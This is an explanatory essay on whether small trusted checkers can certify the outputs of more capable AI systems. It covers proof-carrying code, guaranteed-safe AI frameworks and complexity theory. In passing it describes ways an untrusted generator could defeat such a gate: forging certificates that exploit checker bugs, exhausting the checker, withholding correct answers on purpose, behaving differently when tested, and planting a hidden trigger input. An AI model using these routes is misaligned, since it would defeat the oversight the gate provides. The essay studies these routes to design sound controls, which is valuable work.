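# Checking versus finding proofs: can a small checker certify the outputs of a far more capable AI?

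## What it means to gate an AI's output with a checker

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two large primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering the primes from their product can take thousands of years of processor time. Several AI safety researchers want to use this gap to check the outputs of an AI system that nobody fully understands or trusts. The system would deliver each output with evidence that the output meets a stated requirement. A small program, simple enough for people to trust, would examine the evidence, and only approved outputs would be released. The idea has roots in 1990s computer science.

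On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a series of challenge numbers used to gauge the security of RSA encryption. It is the largest of them factored so far, as Cook noted in *New RSA number factored*. The previous record, RSA-250, dates from February 2020 and took roughly 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to *RSA-250 Factored*, a note from Bruce Schneier's security blog. Confirming Lu's result takes one division. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, printed the larger factor in full, and dividing RSA-260 by it gives the other factor with no remainder. It is less clear whether AI had a part in the work, but this doesn't affect the check. Scientific American reported that Lu seemingly used none, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin, an AI system under development at Cognition.

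Suppose an AI system does Lu's job. The AI is the generator, the untrusted system that produces an output and the evidence for it. The claim is that RSA-260 is the product of two smaller numbers. Those two factors are the certificate, the data that lets someone confirm the claim without repeating the search. Here the factors are also the output, though the output and the certificate usually differ. The checker is the trusted program that reads the claim and the certificate, multiplies the factors, compares the result with RSA-260, and accepts or rejects the claim. The gate is the rule that the output is passed on only if the checker accepts.

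The checker also needs a specification, a formal statement of what the output should satisfy, which takes some care to write even for factoring. "Two whole numbers whose product is N" is inadequate because 1 and N satisfy it. "Two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N" excludes that answer. A user who needs prime factors has to add that requirement, and the checker then has to test each factor for primality. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly to ensure that an accepted output meets the specification. Here it includes the multiplication routine, the processor that runs it, the stored copy of N, and the mechanism that holds back rejected outputs, but not the generator.

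Two properties make a checker useful. Write V for the checker, x for a claim and c for a certificate.

- V is sound if, for every x and every c, V(x, c) = accept implies that x is true.
- V is complete if, for every true x of the given kind, some c exists with V(x, c) = accept.

Neither definition mentions the generator. Soundness covers every string that anyone or anything could submit, so the sender's ability and intentions make no difference. Even a superintelligent system cannot pass off a prime as a product of two smaller numbers, because no pair exists that the checker would accept. Soundness also doesn't depend on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports factoring the 240-digit RSA-240 with significantly less computation than earlier records had suggested. Faster factoring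 narrows the gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them, but the check remains just as reliable.

A rejection carries much less information than an acceptance. Suppose a generator claims that 91 is a product of two smaller whole numbers and offers 3 and 31 as the certificate. The checker rejects this because 3 times 31 is 93, yet the claim is true, since 91 is 7 times 13. A claim is false only if every possible certificate fails, and the checker has tested only one. A generator that is incompetent or deliberately withholds a correct answer can therefore always cause a rejection, and the checker can't make it produce a better output.

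### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems had a version of this problem long before AI did. A user may want to run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it runs fastest and can do the most damage. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that such code come with a formal proof of its safety, and called the result proof-carrying code.

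The operating system publishes a safety policy in three parts: a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula (the safety predicate), a set of axioms and proof rules, and a precondition, which states what the system guarantees when it calls the code. The producer writes a program, computes its safety predicate, proves it, and sends the program and proof together. The operating system then recomputes the predicate from the code it received and checks that the proof proves that exact formula. Recomputing the predicate makes tampering harmless. Someone who alters the code in transit will very likely change its predicate, and the old proof will not prove the new one. If an altered program and an altered proof still match, the new program also obeys the policy.

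In one of their examples, the operating system keeps a table with two words for each process, a tag and a data word. A process may read both of its own words, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. For a seven-instruction program that increments the data word, the safety predicate requires that in every state satisfying the precondition, both addresses are readable, and the data address is writable if the tag is not zero. Validating the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

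Necula and Lee also wrote four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to generate a proof when it needed no human help. Validation took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds, three to four orders of magnitude less. The proofs were about three times as long as the code, and the proof checker was about five pages of C. Once validated, the filters ran with no further checks and were about ten times faster than filters for the interpreter then in common use.

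The check certified that a filter reads only the packet and a small scratch area, writes only to the scratch area, branches only forwards (so that it must terminate) and leaves certain registers alone. The policy put no condition on the filter's result, so a filter that met these conditions would have passed even if it threw away every packet its owner wanted.

The advantage of proof-carrying code over older methods was that nobody had to vouch for the code. Cryptographic signatures can show that code comes from a trusted person, but as Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) points out, trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The receiver of proof-carrying code has to trust only the implementation of a simple validation algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. The certificate does not have to be a complete proof. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009)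 gives the example of Java bytecode, where the certificate is only type annotations and the checker is a type checker.

The approach has recently returned to operating systems. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel once a built-in analyser, the eBPF verifier, has judged them safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records in sequence into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes u bytes, the second takes at most 800 − u, so the records always fit. The analyser tracks the two sizes separately, finds that each lies between 0 and 800, concludes that their sum may reach 1,600, and rejects the program. Its rejection therefore doesn't show that a program is unsafe. An untrusted solver outside the kernel can produce a certificate of 33 steps and 852 bytes that proves the records fit.

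### From kernel extensions to AI systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people on proof-carrying code. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge needed, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. AI may do every step except the specification, which humans write with AI assistance. They write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the knowledge, and ordinary verified software would use it.

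The checker in this plan must certify far more than memory safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only code with a proof of compliance, and "provable contracts" that govern physical devices, so that a DNA synthesis machine or a drone would not operate without a proof that the action is safe. They base their confidence on the soundness argument above, that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and on the fact that proofs take little computation to check.

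*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system, or a single output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Every output needs the verifier's approval. For a DNA screening system, the specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease.

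The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe is broader than a checker, because it may search for a proof as well as check one, and it need not use proofs at all. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through test suites and automated attacks, to level 9, which gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Formal proof belongs at level 9, with a bound of zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that formal proofs don't need level 10, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them.

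The proof establishes safety only "relative to the world model", and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how much errors in the model weaken the assurance. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

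The best-known part of the case is the claim that the checker can be very small. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is easy, and said that 300 lines of Python are enough to check that a proof is valid. According to the 2023 paper, that is the size of a verifier for Metamath, a bare-bones formal language for mathematics, and the verifier runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The figure is quite believable for checking proofs in a fixed logic, but it excludes the Python interpreter, the machine underneath and, most importantly, the specification, which can be of any length. The same talk reported that AI systems given only a specification produced verified code in 82 per cent of attempts in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Those languages have their own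 checkers, so the success rates do not apply to the 300-line verifier.

### Four separate questions

A small checker addresses only part of the concern about gating an AI's output. That concern raises four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

Every composite number has a certificate that it is composite, but not every claim is sure to have a certificate that is practical to check. Complexity theorists use the name NP for the class of claims whose certificates are short and quick to check, and the claim "no attack on this system succeeds" is not guaranteed to belong to it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in all models has a proof. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, because computers have finitely many states. That inference requires that no proof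 of any length exists, so failing to find one is not enough. A true safety property of a finite machine does have a proof, but the only one may be a check of every state, and a machine with 300 bits of memory already has more states than the observable universe has atoms.

Even if checking time is only proportional to the length of the proof, an astronomically long proof will take too long to check. A hostile generator can also submit certificates designed to exhaust the checker. Cai and colleagues gave their checker time and memory budgets proportional to the size of its input. If it runs out of either, it rejects, which they say "sacrifices precision, never safety".

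A checking algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. Before building their own checker, Keel, Cai and colleagues examined an earlier in-kernel checker for Linux, about five thousand lines of C, and found 13 bugs. Some proof steps accepted whatever conclusion the user had supplied, and the researchers showed that forged certificates could get unsafe programs past the check. A more capable generator is better at finding such bugs. Keeping the trusted part of the checker small helps. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a tool for optimising programs in the teaching language Scratch, in which 5,352 lines of code are outside the trusted part and so cannot cause a false acceptance, but an audit of the tool still found false acceptances. Keel comes with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness, but its users must still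 trust the C compiler, the formal account of machine arithmetic and the part of Linux that specifies what needs proving.

A checker can certify a formal claim that doesn't match what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers the hard cases, and measurable stand-ins tend to diverge from the real thing once a capable system optimises for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A gate makes this worse when many different outputs would pass. A generator asked to factor RSA-260 has only one correct answer to give, but countless programs satisfy any given safety policy, and a generator with aims of its own may submit whichever program serves them best. The advocates' most convincing examples are narrow for this reason: a machine that nobody can log into without valid credentials,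 or a synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. For broader specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose candidates and find cases where two candidates disagree. That may well help the people who write specifications, but no certificate can show that a specification is the one they meant.

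## Theory: claims that have short certificates

Once people have settled on a specification, a gate can enforce it only if correct outputs have practical certificates. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes that requirement exact with the class NP. Its definition takes soundness and completeness and adds two limits. Write |x| for the length of a claim x in symbols. A kind of claim is in NP if there is a checker V and a fixed power k such that:

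- x is true exactly when V(x, c) = accept for some certificate c of at most |x|^k symbols;
- V always finishes within |x|^k steps.

A running time is polynomial if it stays below a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the claims that a program can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP problem is whether everything in NP is also in P.

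The limit on length excludes many claims that have certificates. A record of a program's whole run certifies that the program eventually stops, but the run may be longer than any fixed power of the program's length. Stephen Cook pointed out in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that removing the limit turns NP into a much larger class, which includes questions that no program can decide.

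### Satisfiability

The standard example of an NP claim is that some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Here is a small formula with four variables:

(a or b or c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or c or not d) and (not b or not c or not d)

A certificate is an assignment, such as a, b and c true and d false. The checker looks for one true entry in each bracket. It finds them after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 lookups, nine in all, and accepts. Checking any assignment takes at most 15 lookups, so trying all 2^4 = 16 takes at most 240. A search that starts with everything false and counts upwards in binary would succeed on its third attempt, because six of the sixteen assignments work. The search takes longest for formulas with one satisfying assignment or none.

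With 100 variables and 400 brackets, a check takes at most 1,200 lookups. There are 2^100 assignments, about 1.3 × 10^30, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Real solvers simplify the formula as they go instead of trying every assignment. Cook could not find formulas that forced one such procedure, by Davis and Putnam, to take more than polynomial time, but other researchers have since found some.

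Cook's main theorem shows that every claim in NP can be translated into a satisfiability problem. Given any NP checker V and any claim x, the construction produces a formula whose variables describe a run of V: the symbol in each memory cell at each step, the cell being read, and V's internal state. The formula's bracketed conditions require the run to start from x, follow V's rules and end in acceptance. They leave the certificate unspecified, so any satisfying assignment contains a certificate that V accepts. Since the formula is only polynomially longer than x, a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every claim in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete.

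Leonid Levin published the same discovery in the Soviet Union in 1973. He studied how to find a solution, while Cook had asked only whether one exists, and the encyclopedia article *Cook's theorem* mentions six such search problems. For satisfiability the two tasks are nearly the same, because a program that only answers yes or no can be used to find a solution. We set the variable a to true and check whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, a must be false. We then do the same for b and each remaining variable, so after n questions all n variables have values.

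### Searching for proofs

Deciding whether a statement F has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, with the proof as the certificate. A checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and that the last line is F. Here n must be written as n strokes, so that the time allowed for checking grows with n rather than with its number of digits. This problem is also NP-complete, so a fast method for satisfiability would find every proof of manageable length. Without the limit on length, no program can decide for every F whether a proof exists.

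The logician Kurt Gödel asked about the limited version fifteen years before Cook's paper. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs, on the hardest formula F, to determine whether F has a proof of length n. He noted that φ(n) is at least kn for some constant k. If it grew only as fast as kn or kn², machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". A mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless.

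Gödel thought this entirely possible. Trial and error over N candidates takes about N steps, but he knew of other finite problems that a better method solves in about log N or (log N)² steps. Urquhart (2010) writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Most complexity theorists now expect the opposite answer to the one Gödel found plausible.

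### Certificates that rest on a theorem

Gödel also asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a number is prime. "31 is prime" says that no factor exists, so it has no obvious certificate. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short one, using a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas. The certificate for n is a number g together with the prime factors of n − 1. The checker multiplies the factors to confirm that they give n − 1, and then tests two conditions:

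- g^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n;
- for each prime factor q of n − 1, g^((n−1)/q) does not leave remainder 1.

For n = 31, g = 3 works. The prime factors of 30 are 2, 3 and 5. Dividing 3^30 by 31 leaves remainder 1, while dividing 3^15, 3^10 and 3^6 by 31 leaves 30, 25 and 16. The two conditions ensure that the first n − 1 powers of g leave n − 1 different remainders when divided by n, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with n. Those remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to n − 1, so none of these numbers except 1 divides n, and n is prime.

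The checker must also know that 3 and 5 are prime, so each comes with its own certificate (g = 2 works for both), and so on down to 2. The number of primes in the whole certificate grows at most in proportion to the number of digits in n. The powers are also quick to compute, since repeated squaring reaches the exponent for a 130-digit number in about 430 squarings. Writing the certificate may be far harder than checking it, since the generator has to factor n − 1. It may even be harder than deciding whether n is prime, because in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time method that does this without a certificate.

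Optimisation poses a similar difficulty, since "this plan is the best" is a claim about every other plan. Suppose a workshop earns 3 per table and 2 per chair. A table needs two hours of cutting and a chair needs one, with 10 hours available. Each table or chair needs one hour of finishing, with 6 hours available. Four tables and two chairs earn 16. If x is the number of tables and y the number of chairs, the profit is 3x + 2y. The limits are 2x + y ≤ 10 for cutting and x + y ≤ 6 for finishing. Adding them gives 3x + 2y ≤ 16, so no plan earns more than 16.

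This is an example of linear-programming duality. The general problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x lists the quantities to choose, c their values, and A and b the limits. A certificate is a list y of non-negative multipliers, one per limit, with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. For every permitted x,

cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

So yᵀb is an upper bound on the value of any plan, and a plan that reaches it is optimal. In the workshop, both multipliers are 1. Every optimal plan has multipliers whose upper bound equals the plan's value, but this result, called strong duality, is harder to prove.

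An AI system's certificate can be valid before anyone knows whether every true claim has one. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) notes that many mathematical characterisations have an easy half, which shows that a certificate proves the claim (soundness), and a hard half, which shows that a certificate always exists (completeness). One example is a class of networks called perfect graphs. It is easy to show that a graph containing either of two particular patterns is not perfect, but the converse, that every imperfect graph contains one of them, stayed open for more than 40 years. Anyone who found such a pattern during those years already had a valid certificate that the graph was imperfect.

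### Programs that justify their answers

McConnell and colleagues argue that ordinary software should use certifying algorithms. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w, and a simple checker examines all three. They require that the check be trivial to carry out and that there be a short, elementary proof that y is correct whenever the checker accepts w. The second requirement rules out using a log of the program's run as the certificate, because a faulty program can produce an accurate log and a wrong y.

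The idea grew out of a mistake in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher maintained. In 1991 they added a program to test whether a graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it on paper without crossing lines. The underlying algorithm was correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They needed some days to find the bug.

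The later version justifies both answers. For a planar graph, it lists the connections around each point in order, and the checker counts the regions that this arrangement creates. With n points, m connections and f regions, a connected graph's arrangement is planar exactly when n + f = m + 2. For a non-planar graph, the program shows where the graph contains one of two small patterns that no planar graph can contain. The planarity program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program, which finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a network, has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

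A checker can still go wrong by checking too little. McConnell and colleagues give the example of sorting, where the checker must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. The checker therefore needs a copy of the input that the generator cannot alter. They also discuss binary search, which looks for a number z in a sorted list. Two neighbouring entries with z strictly between them certify that z is absent only if the list is sorted, and confirming that takes longer than the search. Without that confirmation, the certificate proves only that either z is absent or the list is not sorted.

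Checking an answer can take much less work than computing it only if the generator also supplies a certificate, which is evidence that the answer is correct. If a checker could quickly confirm a bare "yes" or "no", anyone could solve the problem just as quickly by submitting both answers and seeing which one it accepted. The same limit applies to a gate that receives only the word "safe" from an AI system.

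In principle, any deterministic program that handles all inputs can supply evidence for its outputs if someone has formally proved it correct. The evidence is the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. McConnell and colleagues admit that this is impractical. It also saves little work, because the checker replays the run. If certificates must be short and quick to check, a yes-or-no question has a certifying algorithm only if both its true and false instances have such certificates. Satisfiability probably doesn't meet this condition, because a formula with no satisfying assignment has no obvious short certificate.

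Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier proposed a way to check programs that supply no certificate. Their program checker is a randomised procedure that receives a program P, the function P is supposed to compute, and one input x. It may also run P on other inputs it chooses. The checker accepts with high probability if P is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if P is wrong on x. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, it may accept or reject. A grant abstract hosted by Grantome gives the example of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. The checker can easily verify a relabelling that P supplies, but if P reports that none exists, the checker has to run P on other inputs.

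The method treats P as a fixed function whose answer to a question does not depend on earlier questions. An AI system that remembers those questions, or recognises that it is being tested, may not behave this way. A certificate is safer in this respect because the checker reads it without asking the generator any more questions.

### What the gap implies for gating AI

Nobody has proved that finding is harder than checking across NP. Cook called such a proof a potential "major breakthrough", and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026. The Czech site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proof that algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ. That would not prove P ≠ NP, and the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна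 reported in *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* that Anthropic acknowledged no human mathematician had yet checked its proof.

The other claim is that an AI system found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for satisfiability with three entries per bracket. Such an algorithm would refute the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the work must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, twyman, a self-described non-expert, reports the claim second-hand and says that specialists are still reviewing the result. One of them, Ryan Williams, reportedly thinks computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP.

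Even a proof of P ≠ NP would be of little help to a gate's designer. It would show that no program solves every satisfiability formula in polynomial time, but not how long any particular formula takes. A program that happens to have the right assignment stored can print it at once. Polynomial-time checking isn't necessarily fast either, since a checker that needs |x|^5 steps would take 10^30 steps on a claim of a million symbols. The designer has to count or measure the computation needed for the claims at hand.

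If P = NP, most gates would work as before. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, warn that an AI solution to P versus NP would put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk. That danger arises only if the answer is P = NP and comes with a practical algorithm. With such an algorithm, a gate's user might not need the AI, because a trusted program could find the certificates. Gates that rely on cryptography are the exception. Succinct arguments, which are short proofs of correct computation, are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and a practical algorithm for NP would let a generator forge them.

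Levin's 1973 paper also describes a method, now called universal search, that turns any fast checker into a search program. In each round k = 1, 2, 3, …, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ k bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more time. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which limits the round to about 2^k steps in total. The checker tests each candidate certificate that a program prints, and the search stops when the checker accepts one. If some program of ℓ bits can find a certificate and have it checked within t steps, universal search succeeds within about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps.

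For a fixed program, the factor 4 × 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem grows. Universal search is therefore as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. If P = NP, it already solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, though nobody knows which of the programs it runs solves them that fast. The constant is too large for universal search to be useful in practice. For a program of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the factor exceeds 10^301.

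A capable AI system is valuable to a gate because it avoids that factor by proposing good candidates without first trying every short program.

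## Theory: claims with no short certificate, and checks that need an oracle

A single bad input proves that a program has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires accounting for every input. Most safety specifications need the second kind of proof because they require that something never happens. For example, the packet filter must never write outside its scratch area, and the synthesiser must never make a listed pathogen.

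The class coNP contains the denials of NP claims. A kind of claim is in coNP if every false claim of that kind, and no true one, has a short refutation that a checker can confirm quickly. "No assignment makes this formula true" is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment refutes it. So is "no n-bit input crashes this program within n² steps".

That definition guarantees evidence only against false claims. Some true coNP claims also have short certificates. For example, a factor would refute "31 is prime", and Pratt's certificate confirms it. If every true coNP claim had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class, but most complexity theorists expect that they differ. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a program could quickly decide any NP claim, and reversing its answer would decide the claim's denial, so NP and coNP would be the same.

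### Short proofs for every tautology

A tautology is a logical formula that is true under every assignment. A formula F has no satisfying assignment exactly when "not F" is a tautology, so a certificate that F has none is a proof that "not F" is a tautology. Cook and Reckhow studied how long the shortest such proofs must be in *The relative efficiency of propositional proof systems* (1979). They define a proof system as a checker that takes a formula and a proposed proof, runs in time polynomial in their combined length, and accepts some proof exactly when the formula is a tautology. The proof may be any length. A full truth table qualifies, though for 100 variables it has about 10^30 rows.

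Some proof system proves every tautology F in at most |F|^k symbols, for a fixed k, if and only if NP = coNP. For the "if" direction, suppose NP = coNP. The set of tautologies is in coNP, because one falsifying assignment shows that a formula is not a tautology. The set is therefore also in NP, and the checker that the definition of NP provides is the proof system.

For the other direction, suppose such a proof system exists and take any false NP claim x. Cook's translation turns x into a formula A(x) that no assignment satisfies. "Not A(x)" is then a tautology, and its short proof certifies that x is false. Every true coNP claim therefore has a short certificate, so coNP is contained in NP. Swapping claims with their denials shows that NP is also contained in coNP.

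Cook and Reckhow knew of no upper bound on proof length better than exponential for any proof system. If NP and coNP differ, no certificate format gives the checker short certificates for all true claims that a problem has no solution. Letting the checker ask the generator random questions partly overcomes this limit but introduces a small chance of error.

### Pigeons and boxes

Researchers can prove limits on particular proof systems without settling NP versus coNP. One such system, resolution, has a single rule, which derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x). A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated use of the rule produces an empty bracket, which nothing can make true. For example, the rule derives (y) from (x) and (not x or y), then the empty bracket from (y) and (not y).

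The test case is the pigeonhole principle, that n pigeons cannot occupy n − 1 boxes without two sharing a box. To write the opposite as a formula, let p(i, j) mean "pigeon i is in box j". One bracket for each pigeon requires it to be in some box, and one bracket for each box and each pair of pigeons forbids that pair from sharing that box. With 101 pigeons and 100 boxes, the formula has 505,101 brackets, and it is easy to see that no arrangement satisfies them all.

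Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of the pigeonhole formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution proofs. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, credit this as the first proof that resolution is intractable, and note that several others later extended the technique to exponential bounds. The number of steps in a pigeonhole proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, so a checker that reads only resolution proofs would in practice never certify the 101-pigeon case.

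Extended resolution avoids the bound because, unlike plain resolution, it lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. If n pigeons fit into n − 1 boxes, we could remove the last pigeon and the last box, moving any other pigeon in that box to the box the last pigeon left. Then n − 1 pigeons would fit into n − 2 boxes. The new variable q(i, j), meaning "pigeon i is in box j after the move", abbreviates "p(i, j), or both p(i, n − 1) and p(n, j)". In each round, the proof derives the smaller formula from the larger one in a polynomial number of steps. After n − 2 rounds, it reaches the contradiction of two pigeons in one box.

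The checker barely has to grow to allow abbreviations, and it stays sound as long as it confirms that each one uses a variable that has not appeared before. A designer who learns that some claims have no short certificate should therefore ask which proof format that result applies to before giving up on them. Even in strong formats, though, real solvers' proofs have reached terabytes.

### Harder claims

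"White can force a win from this position" means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on until mate. The natural certificate is a complete strategy. If Black has 30 replies at each turn, a strategy ten moves deep has to cover 30^10 (about 590 trillion) lines of play.

Theorists study chess on n by n boards so that they can measure how the difficulty grows with board size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete, provided no rule cuts long games short. EXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve within 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k, and "complete" means that all of them translate into chess positions of polynomial size. Since P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, no polynomial-time program can play this game perfectly, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Short certificates for won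 positions haven't been ruled out, but they would put all of EXPTIME inside NP, which hardly any theorist expects. An AI system could play far better than any person and still have no practical way to show that its move is best.

Even unlimited checking time may not be enough to check claims about what programs do. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide a property of other programs' behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A log of the run can certify that a program halts, but no sound checker can certify every program that never halts, however long the certificates may be. If one could, we could take any program and alternate between running it for another step and testing another possible certificate. Eventually the program would stop or the checker would accept, and we would know whether the program halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine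 this for every program.

The same is true of the claim "this program never enters a harmful state", because a program can simulate another and enter the harmful state only when the simulated program halts. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, such as Necula and Lee's packet filters.

A provable claim may also have no proof of manageable length. If some computable function f bounded proof length in a formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, every provable statement F would have a proof of at most f(|F|) symbols, where |F| is the length of F. A program could then decide whether any given F is provable by testing every string up to that length. No program can decide this, so no such f exists. Even if the bound is 2^n or a tower of n twos, where n is the statement's length, some provable statement has no proof within it.

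A stronger system can shorten some of these proofs enormously, as Gödel announced in 1936. Suppose S is a consistent system and G is a sentence that means "no proof of this sentence in S has fewer than 10^100 symbols". If G had a shorter proof in S, checking that proof within S would prove G false, and S would be inconsistent. So G is true. G can also be proved in S by checking all the shorter strings, but that proof has at least 10^100 symbols. The argument above takes only a few lines because it assumes that S is consistent, which S cannot prove. For any computable function f, 10^100 can be replaced with a number larger than f(n), where n is the length of the resulting short proof.

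A checker that takes "S is consistent" as an axiom can accept the short proof. Its trusted base then includes one more assumption, and if that assumption is false, the checker may accept false claims.

### When the checker can only ask

Sometimes the checker cannot compute an answer itself and must consult an oracle, a source of answers such as a black-box function, a laboratory or a human judge. For example, a function may return 0 or 1 on each of N inputs, and the checker can learn each value only by querying the function. If the claim is that some input gives 1, that input is the certificate, and one query confirms it.

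If the claim is that no input gives 1, the checker needs all N queries. If it would accept after N − 1 queries that all returned 0, it could be fooled by a function that returns 1 only on the remaining input. The generator could send the same certificate, and the checker would make the same queries, get the same answers and accept a false claim. A longer certificate, a more powerful generator or a chance to question the generator would not help, because the generator can always behave as it would if the function returned 0 everywhere. For a function with 64-bit inputs, querying every input at a billion queries per second would take about 585 years.

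Random sampling helps only if the claim is weaker. A checker that queries q different inputs at random misses a single 1 with probability 1 − q/N. For a million inputs, it needs 990,000 queries to reduce its soundness error, the largest chance of accepting a false claim, to 1 per cent. But if the claim is that fewer than 1 per cent of inputs give 1, then 459 random queries are enough for the same soundness error, however large N is. Sampling is therefore useful against accidental faults that affect many inputs, but nearly useless against a generator that plants one input as a trigger.

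Access to the function's code can make queries unnecessary. Suppose the code squares a whole number x and returns 1 only if the result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The square of an even number leaves remainder 0 and the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1, which proves that the function doesn't return 1 for any x.

However, having a function's code does not guarantee a short proof. For example, if a program evaluates a logical formula on an assignment, the claim that it never returns 1 means that the formula is unsatisfiable. The checker also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. A laboratory or a human judge has no code to read, so checking many claims about the world still requires queries.

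### Wentworth and Christiano

Two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, disagree about how far people can rely on checking being easier than finding. Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is halting: anyone can write a program that halts, but no program can verify halting for every program it receives.

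Several commenters objected that the comparison is unfair because the generator picks one program it understands, while the verifier must handle every program and gets no supporting evidence. One commenter argued similarly that multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming that a number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it. The check would be easy, though, if whoever made the number supplied the factors.

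Christiano uses practical evidence in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, to reject the view that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. He writes that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also complains that Yudkowsky readily grants that an AI has some way to cause trouble, but doesn't equally allow that future researchers may have some way to make a safety proposal work.

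Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in quantifiers. Wentworth's verifier has to be right *for all* submissions, and a comment defending his post adds that an adversary will look for the ones that fool it. Christiano needs only that *there exists* some way to arrange the work so that people can check enough of it. A commenter on Christiano's side applied this to software. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole but easy to confirm a correct report of one, so other AI systems could search for holes and people could check the reports. This replaces a coNP claim with a series of NP claims.

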